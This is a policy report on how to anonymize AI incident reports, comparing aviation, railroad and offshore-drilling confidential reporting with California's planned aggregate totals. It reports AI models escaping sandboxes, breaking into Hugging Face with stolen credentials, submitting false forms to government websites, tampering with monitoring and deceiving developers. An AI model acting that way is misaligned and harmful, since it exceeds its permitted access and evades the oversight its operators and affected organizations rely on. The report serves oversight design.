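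OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The two companies had linked the attack to OpenAI the day before by comparing private evidence. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI service.

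The victim's evidence contained something close to the developer's name. It isn't clear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognized it before the two companies spoke. A clearinghouse that receives raw logs should search them for hostnames, account names and internal project names before looking for subtler clues.

A developer can rule itself out as the subject of an anonymized report only if it would have noticed the incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An OpenAI employee who read an anonymized account that day might have wrongly ruled out OpenAI.

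The five days before OpenAI was identified are weak evidence that a de-identified report would protect a developer. Hugging Face left out OpenAI's name because it didn't know it, and its account lacked most of the clues that OpenAI would have put in its own report. Readers didn't know about ExploitGym, the unreleased model or the escape from a sandbox, and most importantly, they didn't know that a frontier developer was involved. As far as they knew, the source could have been any criminal or government with a capable agent. Readers of a report in a clearinghouse for frontier developers would know from the start that the source was one of those developers, which shrinks the anonymity set from thousands to about six.

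The same case includes a smaller example of a reader guessing from such a short list. Hugging Face's first post didn't name the companies whose models had refused to help. On 22 July Willison guessed Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had now named Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. One guess by one well-informed writer proves little, but all he could learn from the post was that these were frontier models available through commercial services.

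### Anthropic's unnamed government agencies

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) identifies the developer but not the affected organizations. It describes four kinds of behavior, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and other details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because the organizations had asked it to. It did disclose that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

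The identities of two of the victims became public the same day. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues about the 20 visa applications, and the Philadelphia police announced that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to their website for unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) covered the police statement when Anthropic had not yet published its report. Anthropic had notified the police two days earlier.

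The names came from people who already knew them, so the case can't show whether Anthropic's editing was good enough to stop readers from inferring them. "A sensitive form on a real website" could describe thousands of government pages, and the State Department would have been a poor guess. Even if the editing had been tested and had worked, the result wouldn't apply to developers, because the victim could have been any of thousands of American public bodies, while there are only a few frontier developers.

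The way the names got out does carry over. Something similar had happened in July, when OpenAI's updates did not name the other services its agents had used, but one of them, the cloud company Modal, soon identified itself, as Forlini reported. Victims who can reveal themselves can also name the developer. A calculation based on the clues in a report will not account for people who already know its source, so a clearinghouse should list them all and ask which of them have agreed to keep quiet.

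### How METR handled four named companies

METR tried another arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It named the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and let each control its own secrets. The report is a risk assessment, not an incident report, but METR faced much the same problem of how to publish what four recognizable companies had told it in confidence.

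METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have any of it redacted or anonymized. METR wrote the public report itself, and its agreements gave the companies no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

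This has a clear advantage over having an editor guess which details are clues, because the company knows which of its facts are already public, which partners would recognize a detail, and what its rivals have heard. But it can't easily judge how its facts will look beside those of three other companies, and the courtesy draft gave it a chance to check.

Anonymizing a fact in such a report gives the company limited protection. If METR writes that "one participant" did something, the public can narrow it down to four companies, and each of the other participants can narrow it down to three because it can rule itself out. Careful wording doesn't change this. Redacting the fact would better protect a company that wants to hide something damaging.

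METR disclosed the arrangement's drawbacks. Any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether others joined and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

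A clearinghouse could follow these steps in the same order, starting with a private version, then having the company review the confidential facts, and then publishing an independently written version. It should be more cautious about letting companies withdraw incidents without public notice, because a company that has seen the draft will be most tempted to withdraw when the incident is embarrassing. Publishing the number of withdrawn reports would at least show readers how many are missing.

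### Asking informed readers to guess

Calculations and company reviews both depend on someone imagining what readers know. A clearinghouse can also find out directly, by giving the draft to people who resemble its readers and asking them to name the developer. A workable version might go like this:

1. Before anyone sees the draft, staff write down what result would count as a failure.
2. They recruit about ten readers who know the field but not the incident, such as former employees of several developers, security researchers and journalists, and have them sign confidentiality agreements.
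3. Each reader divides 100 points among the possible developers, knowing only that one of them had an incident.
4. Each reader then gets the draft and an hour with public sources, divides the points again, and notes which details changed their mind.
5. Staff compare the answers with the truth.

Step 3 matters because some readers will name the most famous developer whatever the draft contains. If that developer is the source, they will be right, but not because of the draft. The difference between the two sets of points measures how much the draft revealed about the source.

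The failure threshold should depend mainly on the best guesser rather than the average, because a single reader who works out the answer can publish it. Staff might fail a draft if any reader assigns more than a 50% probability to the right developer because of a detail in the text. In the worked example, a draft with only the capability clue would pass if tested on members of the public, who would put A at 37.5%, but fail if tested on someone from B, who would put A at 60%. The panel therefore needs at least a few people who know what a rival knows.

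The number of correct guesses is a useful second check. If ten readers choose at random among five developers, two will be right on average, and five or more will be right only about 3% of the time. Five correct first choices would be a strong sign that the draft identifies the developer, unless the readers already favored that developer in step 3.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. If one informed reader in ten could identify the developer, a panel of ten would contain no such reader about 35% of the time. Staff would need 29 readers to bring that below 5%, and it may be hard to find 29 people who know the industry well and have no stake in the answer. Each extra reader could also leak the draft.

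Staff should also look at confident wrong answers. If several readers are sure that a report about A is about B, the clearinghouse would have to treat that as a failure too. Once the report was published, B could lose customers over an incident at A, and could clear its name only by publicly denying that the report was about it.

When a draft fails, the notes from step 4 show which detail to make less specific. The revised version needs new readers, because the previous readers will remember the earlier draft. In such a small field, new readers will run out quickly, so it makes sense to save the panel for reports that have already passed the paper exercise.

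Language models could do some of the early rounds. They are cheap, can read the same draft many times, and know a lot about AI companies. But sending a confidential draft to a commercial model may expose it to the developer it describes or to a rival. Clearinghouse staff could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers. Hugging Face did this when it analyzed the attack, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Web searches by the model or by human readers could still reveal what the clearinghouse is working on.

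The result also goes out of date quickly. A draft about an agent that broke into an AI platform might have passed the test on 20 July 2026, but by the next evening anyone who followed the news could have named OpenAI. Staff should search for new disclosures on the day of publication and rerun the test if they find one that matches the incident.

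## What confidential reporting in other industries shows

Proposals for AI incident reporting often use aviation as their model. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected candid accounts of mistakes since 1976, and people clearly use it. American railroads copied the design with much less success. The offshore oil industry has a different kind of scheme, which is a closer match for frontier AI than the aviation or railroad schemes because it includes only a few dozen companies.

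### How the aviation system works

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain on the approach to an airport near Washington. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program the next spring. It then had NASA receive the reports, because it expected people to tell more to an agency that couldn't penalize them.

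NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in flying describes what happened, online or by post. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it.
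3. Analysts pick out the reports that deserve closer study, combine accounts of the same event, and may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove the remaining identifying details and add the record to a public database. NASA destroys the original.

A report is therefore confidential when it arrives and nearly anonymous after processing, because NASA no longer knows who sent it. Staff can question the reporter before removing the name, so NASA doesn't have to choose between confidential and anonymous filing. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still attached.

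The FAA gives reporters two kinds of legal protection. It won't use an ASRS report as evidence in an enforcement case, again except for crimes and accidents. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record that the person broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension. The waiver has four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
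- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A pilot proves the last of these with the returned strip. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using the system. Another radio call had blocked part of an instruction from air traffic control, so he thought he had permission to enter busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He did no harm, but the same confusion could be dangerous for someone else in worse conditions. Reporting it gave him limited immunity for an honest mistake.

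NASA shares the lessons with the industry through the database, a monthly newsletter called *CALLBACK*, and the alerts. It had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. One concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport agreed to enlarge the painted X on a closed area and move it closer to the runway.

### Hiding one pilot among hundreds of thousands

NASA received 106,087 aviation safety reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. The United States then had roughly 800,000 licensed pilots, including students. Controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics can also report.

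With that many possible reporters, NASA can leave a lot of detail in a record. A detail that fits one pilot in a thousand still leaves about 800 candidates, and a second, independent detail that fits one in ten of those leaves 80. Among six AI developers, a detail that fits half of them leaves three, and another like it leaves one or two. The large number of reports also helps, because a report of a missed instruction or a wrong altitude resembles hundreds of others in the database.

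The FAA's rules state that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. This is the agency's account of its own program, and it covers only leaks. Readers may still have recognized flights from the reports, and an airline that knows which crew was flying could probably do so quite often.

ASRS removes the names of companies as well as people, according to NASA (2021). But the reporter seeking protection is usually an individual rather than a company, and there are many airlines. An older NASA fact sheet counted 59 that passed on reports from their internal programs.

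Aviation also differs from AI in that the reporter and the problem are often separate. NASA could tell Los Angeles airport exactly which markings were confusing without revealing which pilot had complained. When a frontier developer reports that its model escaped from a sandbox, the problem is in the company's own system, so an editor can't describe it in much detail without pointing to the company.

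The aviation model therefore suits an AI lab's employees better than the lab itself, although even they belong to a much smaller pool of possible reporters than pilots do. Licensed pilots outnumber the staff of a 3,000-person developer by more than 200 to one.

### Why most railroads stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot program in 2007. NASA receives and de-identifies the reports here too, then sends each one to a review team for the railroad concerned. The team, usually made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, looks for the cause and recommends a fix.

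Pilots can use ASRS without their employer's permission, but railroad workers can use C3RS only if their railroad has signed an agreement with the FRA. Under that agreement, the railroad gives up the right to discipline workers for most of the mistakes they report. C3RS therefore depends on companies that lose some power by joining.

As of August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 railroads took part in the close call reporting system, covering about 23% of eligible employees, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO asked 14 of the other railroads, including all seven of the largest freight railroads, why they had stayed out. Each could give more than one reason.

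| Reason | Railroads, out of 14 | Does it concern anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| They had their own reporting systems | 10 | no |
| They objected to the limits on discipline | 6 | no |
| The information arrived too slowly | 5 | partly, because NASA holds reports for at least 30 days to protect employees |
| They doubted the system's confidentiality | 5 | yes |

The answers suggest that anonymity was a secondary problem, though the sample was small and GAO did not choose it to represent the whole industry. Three of the six railroads that objected to the discipline rules worried that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment, and removing more details from the reports wouldn't have addressed that worry.

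When railroads did raise confidentiality, they were mostly unsure whether the system could provide it. One small freight railroad told GAO that it had so few employees and incidents that it would struggle to keep anyone's identity hidden. A large one worried that if an FRA inspector sat on the review team, what the inspector heard there might affect later inspections. GAO didn't record any railroad that stayed out because the public might recognize the company.

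The public might well be able to identify a railroad from a report that doesn't name it. NASA removes railroads' names from the C3RS database, but the Federal Railroad Administration publishes a list of participants, *Participating Railroads*. The list includes Strasburg Rail Road and Steamtown National Historic Site, both of which run steam trains for visitors. If a report mentioned a steam locomotive, most readers could narrow the railroad down to a very short list.

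Small numbers also caused trouble inside the program. One short-line railroad had produced a single report since joining in 2019, and a passenger railroad had produced five. People at another short-line railroad thought employees might not trust the promise of confidentiality at a company that size. The FRA responded by paying a nonprofit, the Short Line Safety Institute, to act as a joint review team for several small railroads. Each report then goes to reviewers who don't work for the railroad and who also see other companies' reports.

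The call-backs were important because many reports lacked detail. One review team received a report that said only "I was speeding." NASA told GAO that 73% of reports in the previous year had needed a call for more detail and that 60% of those calls succeeded, which implies that about three in ten reports stayed unclear. Some workers don't answer because they don't recognize the number or worry about confidentiality, and many can't use their phones at work.

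The largest railroads promised to join the Close Call Reporting System after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Five months later they still hadn't joined, and they wanted the power to discipline employees in some cases, according to Trains' *Class I railroads have yet to join Close Call Reporting System*. Their trade association argued that aviation lets employers punish someone who reports the same violation twice in five years, Fortune (2024) reported. Unions replied that workers avoid the railroads' own hotlines because they fear retribution. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, began a trial for about 1,000 workers in January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024). BNSF also started a trial, but as of September 2025 none of the largest railroads had moved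 beyond trials, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). The FRA still listed Norfolk Southern as a pilot in August 2026.

Railroads used to need a waiver before they could join the confidential reporting program. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) writes that waiver into regulation, which removes some paperwork. Participation remains voluntary. The FRA had never refused a waiver, so the rule probably won't lead many more railroads to join.

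The rule also confirms that a review team can find a worker ineligible for protection after NASA has accepted the report, though the FRA calls this unusual. Workers therefore can't be certain of protection when they file. At one railroad that GAO interviewed, the team spent most of its meetings arguing about eligibility instead of causes. An AI scheme that offers immunity would do better with conditions that reporters can check before filing, like the FAA's 10-day deadline.

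### SafeOCS, where the companies are few

SafeOCS collects reports of equipment failures and near misses from companies that drill for oil and gas in American waters. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which can't issue fines, runs the program, and the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), sponsors it.

Offshore drilling is a small industry. In 2017, 18 of the 25 active operators in the Gulf of Mexico reported failures of the equipment that prevents blowouts, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. By a broader measure, 52 offshore companies gave BSEE annual safety figures for 2023 (BSEE, 2024). That is still several times the number of frontier AI developers.

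Operators must report these equipment failures, while a separate program for near misses and other safety events is largely voluntary. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *General FAQs* set out who can see what:

- BSEE gets an automated email about each equipment failure, containing only the date, the company's name and ID, and a reference number.
- Only the statistics bureau's staff and the agents it appoints can read the report itself. Other agencies can't demand a copy, courts can't order one or admit it as evidence, and journalists can't get it through a freedom-of-information request.
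- Anyone on the bureau's side who releases identifiable data commits a felony, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.
- Everyone else, including BSEE, gets aggregated results in annual reports and online dashboards.

These protections come from a federal law on confidential statistics. The bureau recognizes that deleting a company's name isn't enough to anonymize a report. Its examples of indirect identifiers include location, equipment and links between electronic files.

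The regulator can thus confirm that a company is complying without learning what went wrong. An AI clearinghouse could easily send the same kind of email, but the email would reveal more. Offshore operators reported 994 failures in 2019, when 29 were active, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (2024). That is about 34 per active operator, so it is hard to tell from one email which failure it concerns. If an AI developer filed two reports a year, the email's date alone might be enough to connect a report with an incident in the news.

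Offshore failures also tend to be alike. Just over half of the underwater equipment failures since 2017 were external leaks, and nearly all of those were leaks of control fluid. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) can therefore break failures down by component and cause without making most individual events identifiable. SafeOCS covers few companies but many similar events, and AI doesn't have a comparable pool of incidents yet. A clearinghouse might build one by collecting minor failures, such as blocked attempts to leave a sandbox, as well as dramatic ones.

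Unusual events stand out even in SafeOCS. The same report mentions that one failure in 2023 released 48 barrels of fluid into the sea, only the second loss of that kind since 2017. BSEE collects spill data separately, so its staff may well know which company had the failure, and people at rival companies might too. The company's remaining protection is legal, because BSEE can't get the confidential report and a court can't use it.

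Equipment makers may be easier to identify than operators. The public report discusses types of parts, such as regulators and shuttle valves, and only a handful of companies make underwater blowout preventers, so industry readers may be able to guess whose design is at fault. The bureau's FAQs include no separate promise of confidentiality to manufacturers. An operator must also send its failure report to the manufacturer, so the company best placed to fix a faulty part gets the full details. In AI, the equivalent would be a bank that reports a failure to both the clearinghouse and the developer of the model it was using. The developer would be easier to identify than the bank, because it would have only about five peers while the bank would have thousands.

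SafeOCS also has a second source of data to check its reports against, which AI incident reporting lacks. Drilling companies file weekly activity reports with BSEE, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics compares them with the failure reports to find serious failures that nobody reported. The failure data still has gaps. In October 2025 the bureau received 135 new reports from an industry database, covering failures going back to January 2023, according to its *WCE* dashboard. The 337 failures originally published for 2023, the lowest figure since reporting began, may therefore be an undercount.

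### Mandatory reporting in European aviation

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires reports of aviation safety events and protects the people who make them. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other workers must report listed types of events within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone can report other events voluntarily. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, its final analysis within three months.

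The regulation distinguishes two levels of editing. "Disidentified" information has had personal data such as names and addresses removed. "Anonymisation" also removes any detail that could reveal the reporter or someone else mentioned, including the name of the organization where necessary. National databases must not contain personal details. Authorities publish anonymized, aggregated information in a yearly safety review and may publish anonymized versions of individual reports.

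So the authority knows which airline had the problem, and the editing mostly protects individuals. The limits on punishment also mostly protect individuals. Employers may not penalize staff for what they report, and governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

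Airlines can't decline to join this arrangement, so a version for AI would avoid C3RS's recruitment trouble. It would also let a regulator know which developer had an incident while shielding the engineer who reported it, but it wouldn't hide the developer from the public any better than the American systems do.

### Which features carry over

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it suits AI. Competition may discourage developers from sharing technical details, and AI failures can occur in almost any industry. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs rely on labor unions, which barely exist in AI companies. They also warn that the close relationship the FAA built with airlines could raise fears of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

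The independent receiver is probably the easiest part to copy, but proposals can leave it out. In 2026 a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Linux Foundation published. Accascina points out that its members would run the exchange, with governments and standards bodies as observers, and that no public body would do NASA's job.

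Immunity would be harder to extend to AI companies. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, commented that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer them the deal that pilots get, especially after the summer's string of escaped agents. His concern is reasonable, because the FAA forgives an individual's honest slip, while an AI safe harbor might excuse a large company for a failure that harmed someone else. Flores also noted that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without waiting for a report. Outsiders can't observe what happens inside an AI lab in this way.

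| Feature | Does it depend on large numbers? | Use in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent receiver with no power to punish | no | carries over, if the law also stops other agencies from demanding the files |
| Call-back to the reporter | no | carries over, and is easier with a few companies than with thousands of workers |
| Immunity for honest mistakes | no | carries over well to employees; much more contentious for companies |
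| Legal ban on releasing or using reports | no | carries over, and still helps when readers guess the company |
| Returning the name and destroying the original | partly | useful for employees if the report's contents don't give them away; little use for a company |
| Joint review of several organizations' reports | partly | helps hide employees; adds little for about six developers |
| Checking reports against other records | no | would need logs or activity reports that developers don't currently have to file |
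| Publishing detailed accounts without names | yes | weak protection for a developer |
| Publishing totals | yes, for both companies and events | works for common failures; a rare one may still be recognizable |

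## Publishing totals instead of individual reports

SafeOCS can publish detailed totals because offshore companies report hundreds of similar failures a year. California is about to publish totals for an industry with only a few companies and very few reportable incidents.

### California's annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since the previous report. The quotation is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws forbid it to release.

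The developer's identity isn't on that list, though the word "anonymized" presumably covers it. The law defines neither "anonymized" nor "aggregated" and sets no minimum number of incidents or companies that each figure must cover. Cal OES's reporting page gives no method for combining the reports. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed the handling of incident information among California's open design choices. The new report's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026.

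Legislative staff had described a stronger protection while the bill was still in draft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, stated that the public summaries would not reveal "which large developer the report concerns". The amendment printed in the same document contains no such ban, and its list of forbidden disclosures is almost the same as the one in the final law. Cal OES therefore knows what the staff expected but has no explicit rule against identifying the developer.

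The July draft would also have had the Attorney General write a single, fuller report covering incidents, employee reports and summaries of independent audits. It would have counted thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, losses of control that damaged only property, and the first time a model crossed a danger threshold set by its developer. By 11 September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again, lawmakers had moved the incident report to Cal OES, left employee reports with the Attorney General and dropped the audits. They had also limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

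Those cuts probably made the report harder to anonymize, because fewer qualifying incidents mean smaller totals. Even the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. The first total could easily be zero, even though AI models escaped their test environments dozens of times that year, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A zero wouldn't expose any developer, but readers might take it to mean nothing had happened. The office could prevent this by explaining which kinds of incident fall below the threshold.

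Anonymity may matter for only one of the law's four categories, in which a model deceives its own developer. The other three require deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and the press would probably name the developer long before the annual report came out. Outsiders might never hear about a deception that happened during internal use. For incidents like that, CalMatters (2025) expected the report to show something about what models can do without human direction, but not to identify the models.

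Later totals may be larger. The Governor of California published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include expanding incident reporting, but they are not yet law. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois start in early 2027, so any totals those states publish should come after California's first report.

### Twelve incidents from four developers

A made-up example shows how much a total can reveal. Suppose a clearinghouse has 12 reports from four developers, W, X, Y and Z. Staff sort the incidents in a table by what the model did and by whether the developer was using it internally, a question also on California's form. Staff can see the whole table, but readers see at most the last column.

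| Incident | W | X | Y | Z | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside system, internal use | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Broke into an outside system, public use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tampered with monitoring, internal use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tampered with monitoring, public use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The clearinghouse might publish only the total, 12 incidents. X had 3 of them, so it can work out that the other three developers had 9 between them and that W had at most 9.

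X can set a tighter limit on W's count if it knows that every developer reported at least one incident. Y and Z must then account for at least 2 of the 9, so W had at most 7, which is its actual count. The total alone doesn't show X that W had the most incidents, but people in the industry often have a fair idea of who runs the most tests. The public learns less because it has no incidents of its own to subtract.

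Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish, for example, the combined sales of a region's four cement makers. One standard check is the p-percent rule. It considers the second-largest contributor, which can usually make the best estimate of the largest because it has the most to subtract. Its estimate is too high by exactly the amount that the smaller companies contributed. The rule requires that error to be at least p percent of the largest contribution:

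total − largest − second largest ≥ (p / 100) × largest

In the example, the left side is 12 − 7 − 3 = 2. At p = 10 the right side is 0.7, so the clearinghouse can publish the total. At p = 30 the right side is 2.1, so the total narrowly fails. X's estimate of 9 is about 29% above the true figure of 7, just short of the required 30% margin.

Agencies developed this rule for business statistics, and it has to be adapted for incidents. Everyone knows that a cement maker has sales, so the agency only has to stop rivals from estimating them too closely, but a developer may want to hide that it had any incident at all. The rule also ignores outside knowledge. For example, X improved its estimate from 9 to 7 because it knew that every developer had reported something.

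A total that passes the rule may still reveal too much, but the rule is good at catching the worst cases. A figure with only one or two contributors always fails, because nothing remains after the two largest contributions are subtracted.

### Why hiding one figure means hiding others

Breaking the total down makes it much less safe. At p = 10, only the figure for internal-use break-ins passes. Subtracting W's 4 and another developer's 1 leaves 1, which is more than the required 0.4. The other three figures fail because no more than two developers contributed to any of them. The figure for public-use tampering is the most revealing, since it is a single case from Z.

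Suppression means leaving such a figure out of the published table. If staff suppress only Z's figure, readers see this:

| | Internal use | Public use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside system | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Tampered with monitoring | 3 | hidden | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Anyone can recover the hidden figure by subtracting 3 from 4. If staff also hide that 3, readers can get the same figure by subtracting 2 from the public-use column's total of 3. If staff hide the 2 as well, readers can recover it by subtracting 6 from 8. Staff then have to hide the 6 too, although it passed the test on its own.

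With all four figures hidden, readers can tell from the remaining totals only that between 0 and 3 models tampered with monitoring in public use. That protects Z reasonably well, but the clearinghouse has removed the whole inner table to hide one incident. Leaving out the row and column totals instead wouldn't work if the overall total of 12 were still published, because readers could subtract the other three figures from it to get the hidden one (12 − 6 − 2 − 3 = 1).

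The row and column totals all pass at p = 10, so the clearinghouse could publish the totals by type of incident (8 break-ins and 4 cases of tampering) and by setting (9 in internal use and 3 in public use). Readers would learn what the models did and where, but not how many incidents of each type happened in each setting. The clearinghouse probably can't safely publish much more detail about twelve incidents from four developers.

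### Comparing one release with the next

A table that is safe on its own can reveal details of an individual report when compared with the next table. Suppose the clearinghouse updates its running totals every quarter and receives one new report in the next quarter. The overall total rises from 12 to 13, tampering from 4 to 5, and public-use incidents from 3 to 4.

A reader who subtracts the old figures from the new ones learns that exactly one incident was added, in which a model in public use tampered with its monitoring. Both releases hid the inner table, but comparing them reveals the combination that staff were trying to hide. If one developer had taken a product offline without explanation that quarter, many readers would suspect that developer.

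California's report avoids the simplest version of this attack because each edition covers only incidents reviewed since the last one. Corrections could still reveal information about individual incidents. The law lets developers amend their reports, and if Cal OES later changed a published total from 12 to 11, readers would learn that an incident had been withdrawn or reclassified, and the developer's rivals might already know which one was in dispute.

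Overlapping reports from different governments are another risk. New York and Illinois use essentially California's definition, so one incident could count in all three states. If two states published totals from the same starting date, one through December and the other through January, and the same developers had reported to both, subtracting one total from the other would isolate January's incidents.

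Changes in membership can have a similar effect. If a fifth developer joins the clearinghouse and the total rises from 12 to 20, readers will, rightly or wrongly, attribute most of the increase to the newcomer.

Clearinghouse staff can reduce these risks by using fixed periods that don't overlap and by saving small corrections for the next edition. They should also check each table against everything they have already published. Checking it against other governments' tables is harder, because those governments may publish later and in more detail.

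### Adding random noise

Differential privacy limits what readers can learn by subtraction, even if they already know a lot. Staff add random noise to each figure before publishing it. Adding or removing any one incident can then change the probability of any particular published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and staff choose the number ε (epsilon).

A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 1, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular incident was in the data could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

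Staff usually draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The amount they need depends on how far the thing they are hiding could move the total:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × (largest possible change) / ε

One incident can change the total by 1, so hiding an incident at ε = 1 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published total would be within 3 of the true total about 95% of the time. A true total of 12 would usually appear as a number between 9 and 15, which is rough but usable.

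A developer may need more protection than that, because readers who can't tell whether W had 6 incidents or 7 may still know that it had a lot. If the clearinghouse wants to hide each company's whole contribution and caps each contribution at 7 incidents, removing one company can change the total by at most 7. The noise then needs a standard deviation of about 9.9.

Noise of that size is too large for a total of 12. The published figure would be off by about 5 or more half the time and below zero about 9% of the time. A reader who saw a total of 20 would have little idea whether the true total was 12 or 25.

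Collecting many more incident reports wouldn't solve this. If every number in the example were a thousand times larger, W would contribute 7,000 of 12,000 incidents, and hiding its contribution would take noise with a standard deviation of about 9,900. More reports of minor failures would make it easier to hide any single incident, but not a company that accounts for more than half of the total.

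The protection also weakens with each release. A developer that appears in five annual reports, each with ε = 1, has a combined guarantee of only ε = 5, and e^5 is about 148. Staff can calculate this loss in advance, though, which they can't do with suppression. For frontier developers, differential privacy is a reasonable way to blur individual incidents, but it can't hide a company's record and still leave a useful total.

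### Coarse categories and planted reports

Staff can also limit what reporters write in the first place. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. The paper mainly covers attacks on agents, but it suggests that its way of describing an agent might also suit cases like the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

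To protect privacy, they recommend that standardized reports use categories instead of narrative. For instance, a reporter would choose "stolen credentials" from a list instead of describing how the agent got them. Their example is VERIS, an existing vocabulary for security incidents. They want each category to be broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports.

If categories are too fine, rare combinations can identify a company, and if staff use noise or suppression to prevent that, those combinations can disappear from the results. The worked example has only two kinds of behavior and two settings, yet three of its four combinations failed the p-percent rule. Adding three levels of autonomy would create 12 combinations for 12 incidents. Also adding four kinds of tool failure would create 48, at least 36 of them empty.

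Yet much of what Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to record is this sort of detail. Their list includes the agent's messages, its memory, the tools it used and how much independence it had in practice, which may differ from what its designers intended. They note that a tool may malfunction, or the agent may pick the wrong tool, give it the wrong inputs or use several tools in the wrong order. An engineer would fix each of these problems differently.

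The recommendations address the conflict by separating the evidence a company keeps from the information others receive. The level of detail would depend on whether the report was for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident, or for a court. This division is sensible, but the recommendations don't specify how much detail each audience should get. They also come from pooled expert judgment rather than a trial, and the contributors didn't necessarily endorse the parts outside their own fields.

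The same experts also warned that someone could plant false reports and then use the published totals to learn about a competitor. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack when one participant poses as several.

Suppose the clearinghouse publishes a category only if it contains at least three incidents. Z's single case of public-use tampering would not be published. But if X suspected that a rival had such a case, it could file two false reports in that category. The clearinghouse would then publish a total of 3, and X could subtract its own 2 to learn that another developer had one.

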